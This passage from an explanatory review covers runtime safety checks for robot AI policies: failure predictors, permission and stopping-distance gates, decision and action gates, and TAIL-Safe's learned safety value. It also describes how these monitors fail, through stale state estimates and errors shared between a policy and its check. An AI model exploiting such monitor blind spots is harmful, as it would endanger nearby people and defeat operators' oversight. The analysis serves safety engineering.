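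$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi_F\,\beta}{\pi_F\,\beta + (1-\pi_F)\,\alpha}.$$

In these tests, where more than half of all rollouts failed, the bounds of 20% and 35% meant that at least 71% of alarms were right. For a robot that fails only 20% of the time, the same bounds guarantee only that at least 30% of alarms are right.

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object, which could help an engineer choose a fallback. On skills absent from its training, its top three predictions included the true type 56% of the time, compared with 39% for always choosing the three most common types. But predicting failure early remains difficult. On unseen tasks with a real arm, VLA-TuG caught an average of 26% of failures before the mistake and SAFE caught 25%, while random alarms would catch about 20%. These averages are taken over false-alarm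 rates up to 40%.

### Permission, state and physical limits

A success predictor can't protect a hand resting on the wine rack if its training labels record only where the bottle ends up.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) proposes a gate that applies several separate tests to each movement before the robot carries it out. It checks whether the robot has permission, for example to enter this part of a building, and whether the movement stays within physical limits such as speed and load. It also checks whether the state estimate, the robot's picture of its surroundings, is recent and reliable enough to act on. The gate also requires a suitable fallback and a record of its decision. The paper is a literature review and does not test the gate. Its author, Or, is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this business.

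The paper's main example is a warehouse robot told to move to a pallet. The distance it needs in order to stop safely is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2b} + m,$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t_d$ the delay before it brakes, $b$ its deceleration and $m$ a safety margin. At 1.2 metres a second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs $0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95$ metres. If something blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the gate should not allow the movement. Policy confidence doesn't appear in the formula, so a confidence of 0.99 changes nothing.

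The gate could slow the robot instead of stopping it. At 1 metre a second, the stopping distance is about 0.76 metres, and a lower speed would shorten it. Or's options include modifying a movement in this way, blocking it, switching to a fallback or referring it to a person.

The physical test is only as good as the distance it receives. If the robot relies on an old map that doesn't show a newly placed pallet, it may calculate three metres of clear floor and pass the stopping-distance test. The instruction is harmless, the policy is confident and the motor controller detects no problem with the speed. Only a test of the state estimate, such as one that rejects old maps, would stop the robot. Or's recommendation is to allow a movement only if it satisfies every limit in all the states that the robot can't rule out. If the robot measures 1.1 metres of clear floor with an error of up to 0.3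 metres, the test should use 0.8 metres.

### Where to put the checks

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for similar checks at two points. A decision gate examines the plan before the robot starts and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An action gate then examines each movement command and can alter it to keep the robot within physical limits. The paper calls for both because a collision filter can't recognize that handing someone a knife might be dangerous, and a language model that could is too slow to prevent a collision.

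This position paper has no experiments, but it makes a good case for keeping the checks outside the policy. Safety training can improve a policy's usual behaviour, but if the policy still makes a mistake, nothing stops the bad command from reaching the motors. Kim and colleagues therefore want every command to pass through gates that share as little as possible with the policy, including training data. Engineers could then test and update a gate without retraining the policy.

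The two gates have to work together, because strict rules can leave the robot in a worse position. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks toward its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot while it holds the pan. A better arrangement passes the hazard to the action gate as a minimum distance, such as 1 metre instead of the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision. The robot then slows down and takes the pan to a spot further away, and it stops or asks for help only if it can't keep that distance.

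### A tested check with a recovery step

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built and tested a check that scores three conditions: the target object is in the camera's view, it looks like the objects in the demonstrations, and the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A small network weights the scores by the stage of the task, because the gripper hides the object during a grasp. The result is a number $r$ that is positive when the conditions are good enough.

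Conditions can be fine now and bad a second later, so TAIL-Safe also learns a safety value for each state $s$ and action $a$:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \min\bigl(r(s_t,a_t),\; \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor for later steps. If the scores over the next four steps are 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, their average is positive, but with $\gamma$ close to 1 the safety value is about −0.2, because one bad moment can ruin the task. When the value is negative, the system adjusts the proposed movement in small steps in the direction that raises the value. If ten adjustments aren't enough, the robot halts.

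Learning the value requires examples of failure, so Ahmed and Begum collected about 500 rollouts per task in a simulated copy of the scene, which took about 20 minutes to build from photographs. They then moved and rotated the objects and tested a flow-matching policy on two tabletop tasks, with 50 real rollouts per task and condition. The success rate rose from 20–25% to 100%.

The improvement is too large to be chance, although 50 successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 94%. One of the published rates can't be exact, because 25.0% of 50 rollouts is 12.5. The result applies only to small changes, because the objects were moved by at most 5 centimetres and turned by at most 30 degrees. Ahmed and Begum found that the safety value became unreliable beyond that range. The simulation also slightly overestimated success, predicting it for 8% of the grasps that failed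 in reality.

On held-out data, the safety value separated safe from unsafe states with an AUROC of 0.993. Ahmed and Begum also tested disagreement among five separately trained policies, which had an AUROC of 0.525 because the policies tended to agree on the same wrong movement. The safety value had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, which would be very poor for a probability but hardly matters here because the gate uses only whether the value is above or below zero.

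### When the checks are wrong too

Independent checks can be wrong too, because they also depend on cameras and on rules that somebody had to write. For example, TAIL-Safe uses the policy's own image features to test whether an object looks familiar. If those features make a jar look like a bottle, both the policy and the check will be wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that language models from different companies may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes.

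Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous movement 5% of the time and the check misses one in ten of these. If the errors are unrelated, 0.5% of proposed movements are dangerous and get through. But if half of the dangerous proposals come from glare that also blinds the check, all of those get through along with a tenth of the rest, which makes 2.75%. The check still stops almost half of the dangerous movements, but 5.5 times as many get through as when the errors are unrelated.

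Kim and colleagues reply that guardrails don't have to be perfect, because their value comes from not relying on any single model to be right. That is a fair answer if the errors are at least partly independent. Engineers can make this more likely by, for example, pairing a camera with a distance sensor that isn't affected by the same glare. A check can also be designed to favor caution when it fails. When TAIL-Safe can't find the object in the image, it sets the grasp score to zero, which pushes the result toward "unsafe". Slow checks are another problem, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate could keep the robot's movements conservative until the decision gate finishes.

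The reply is weaker when the rules are incomplete. A rule to stay 30 centimetres away from people protects a hand on the wine rack even if whoever wrote it never thought of wine racks. But a robot that pours wine for a child breaks no rule about distance, speed or force, so the decision gate will allow it unless somebody foresaw the case or a model in the gate recognises it.
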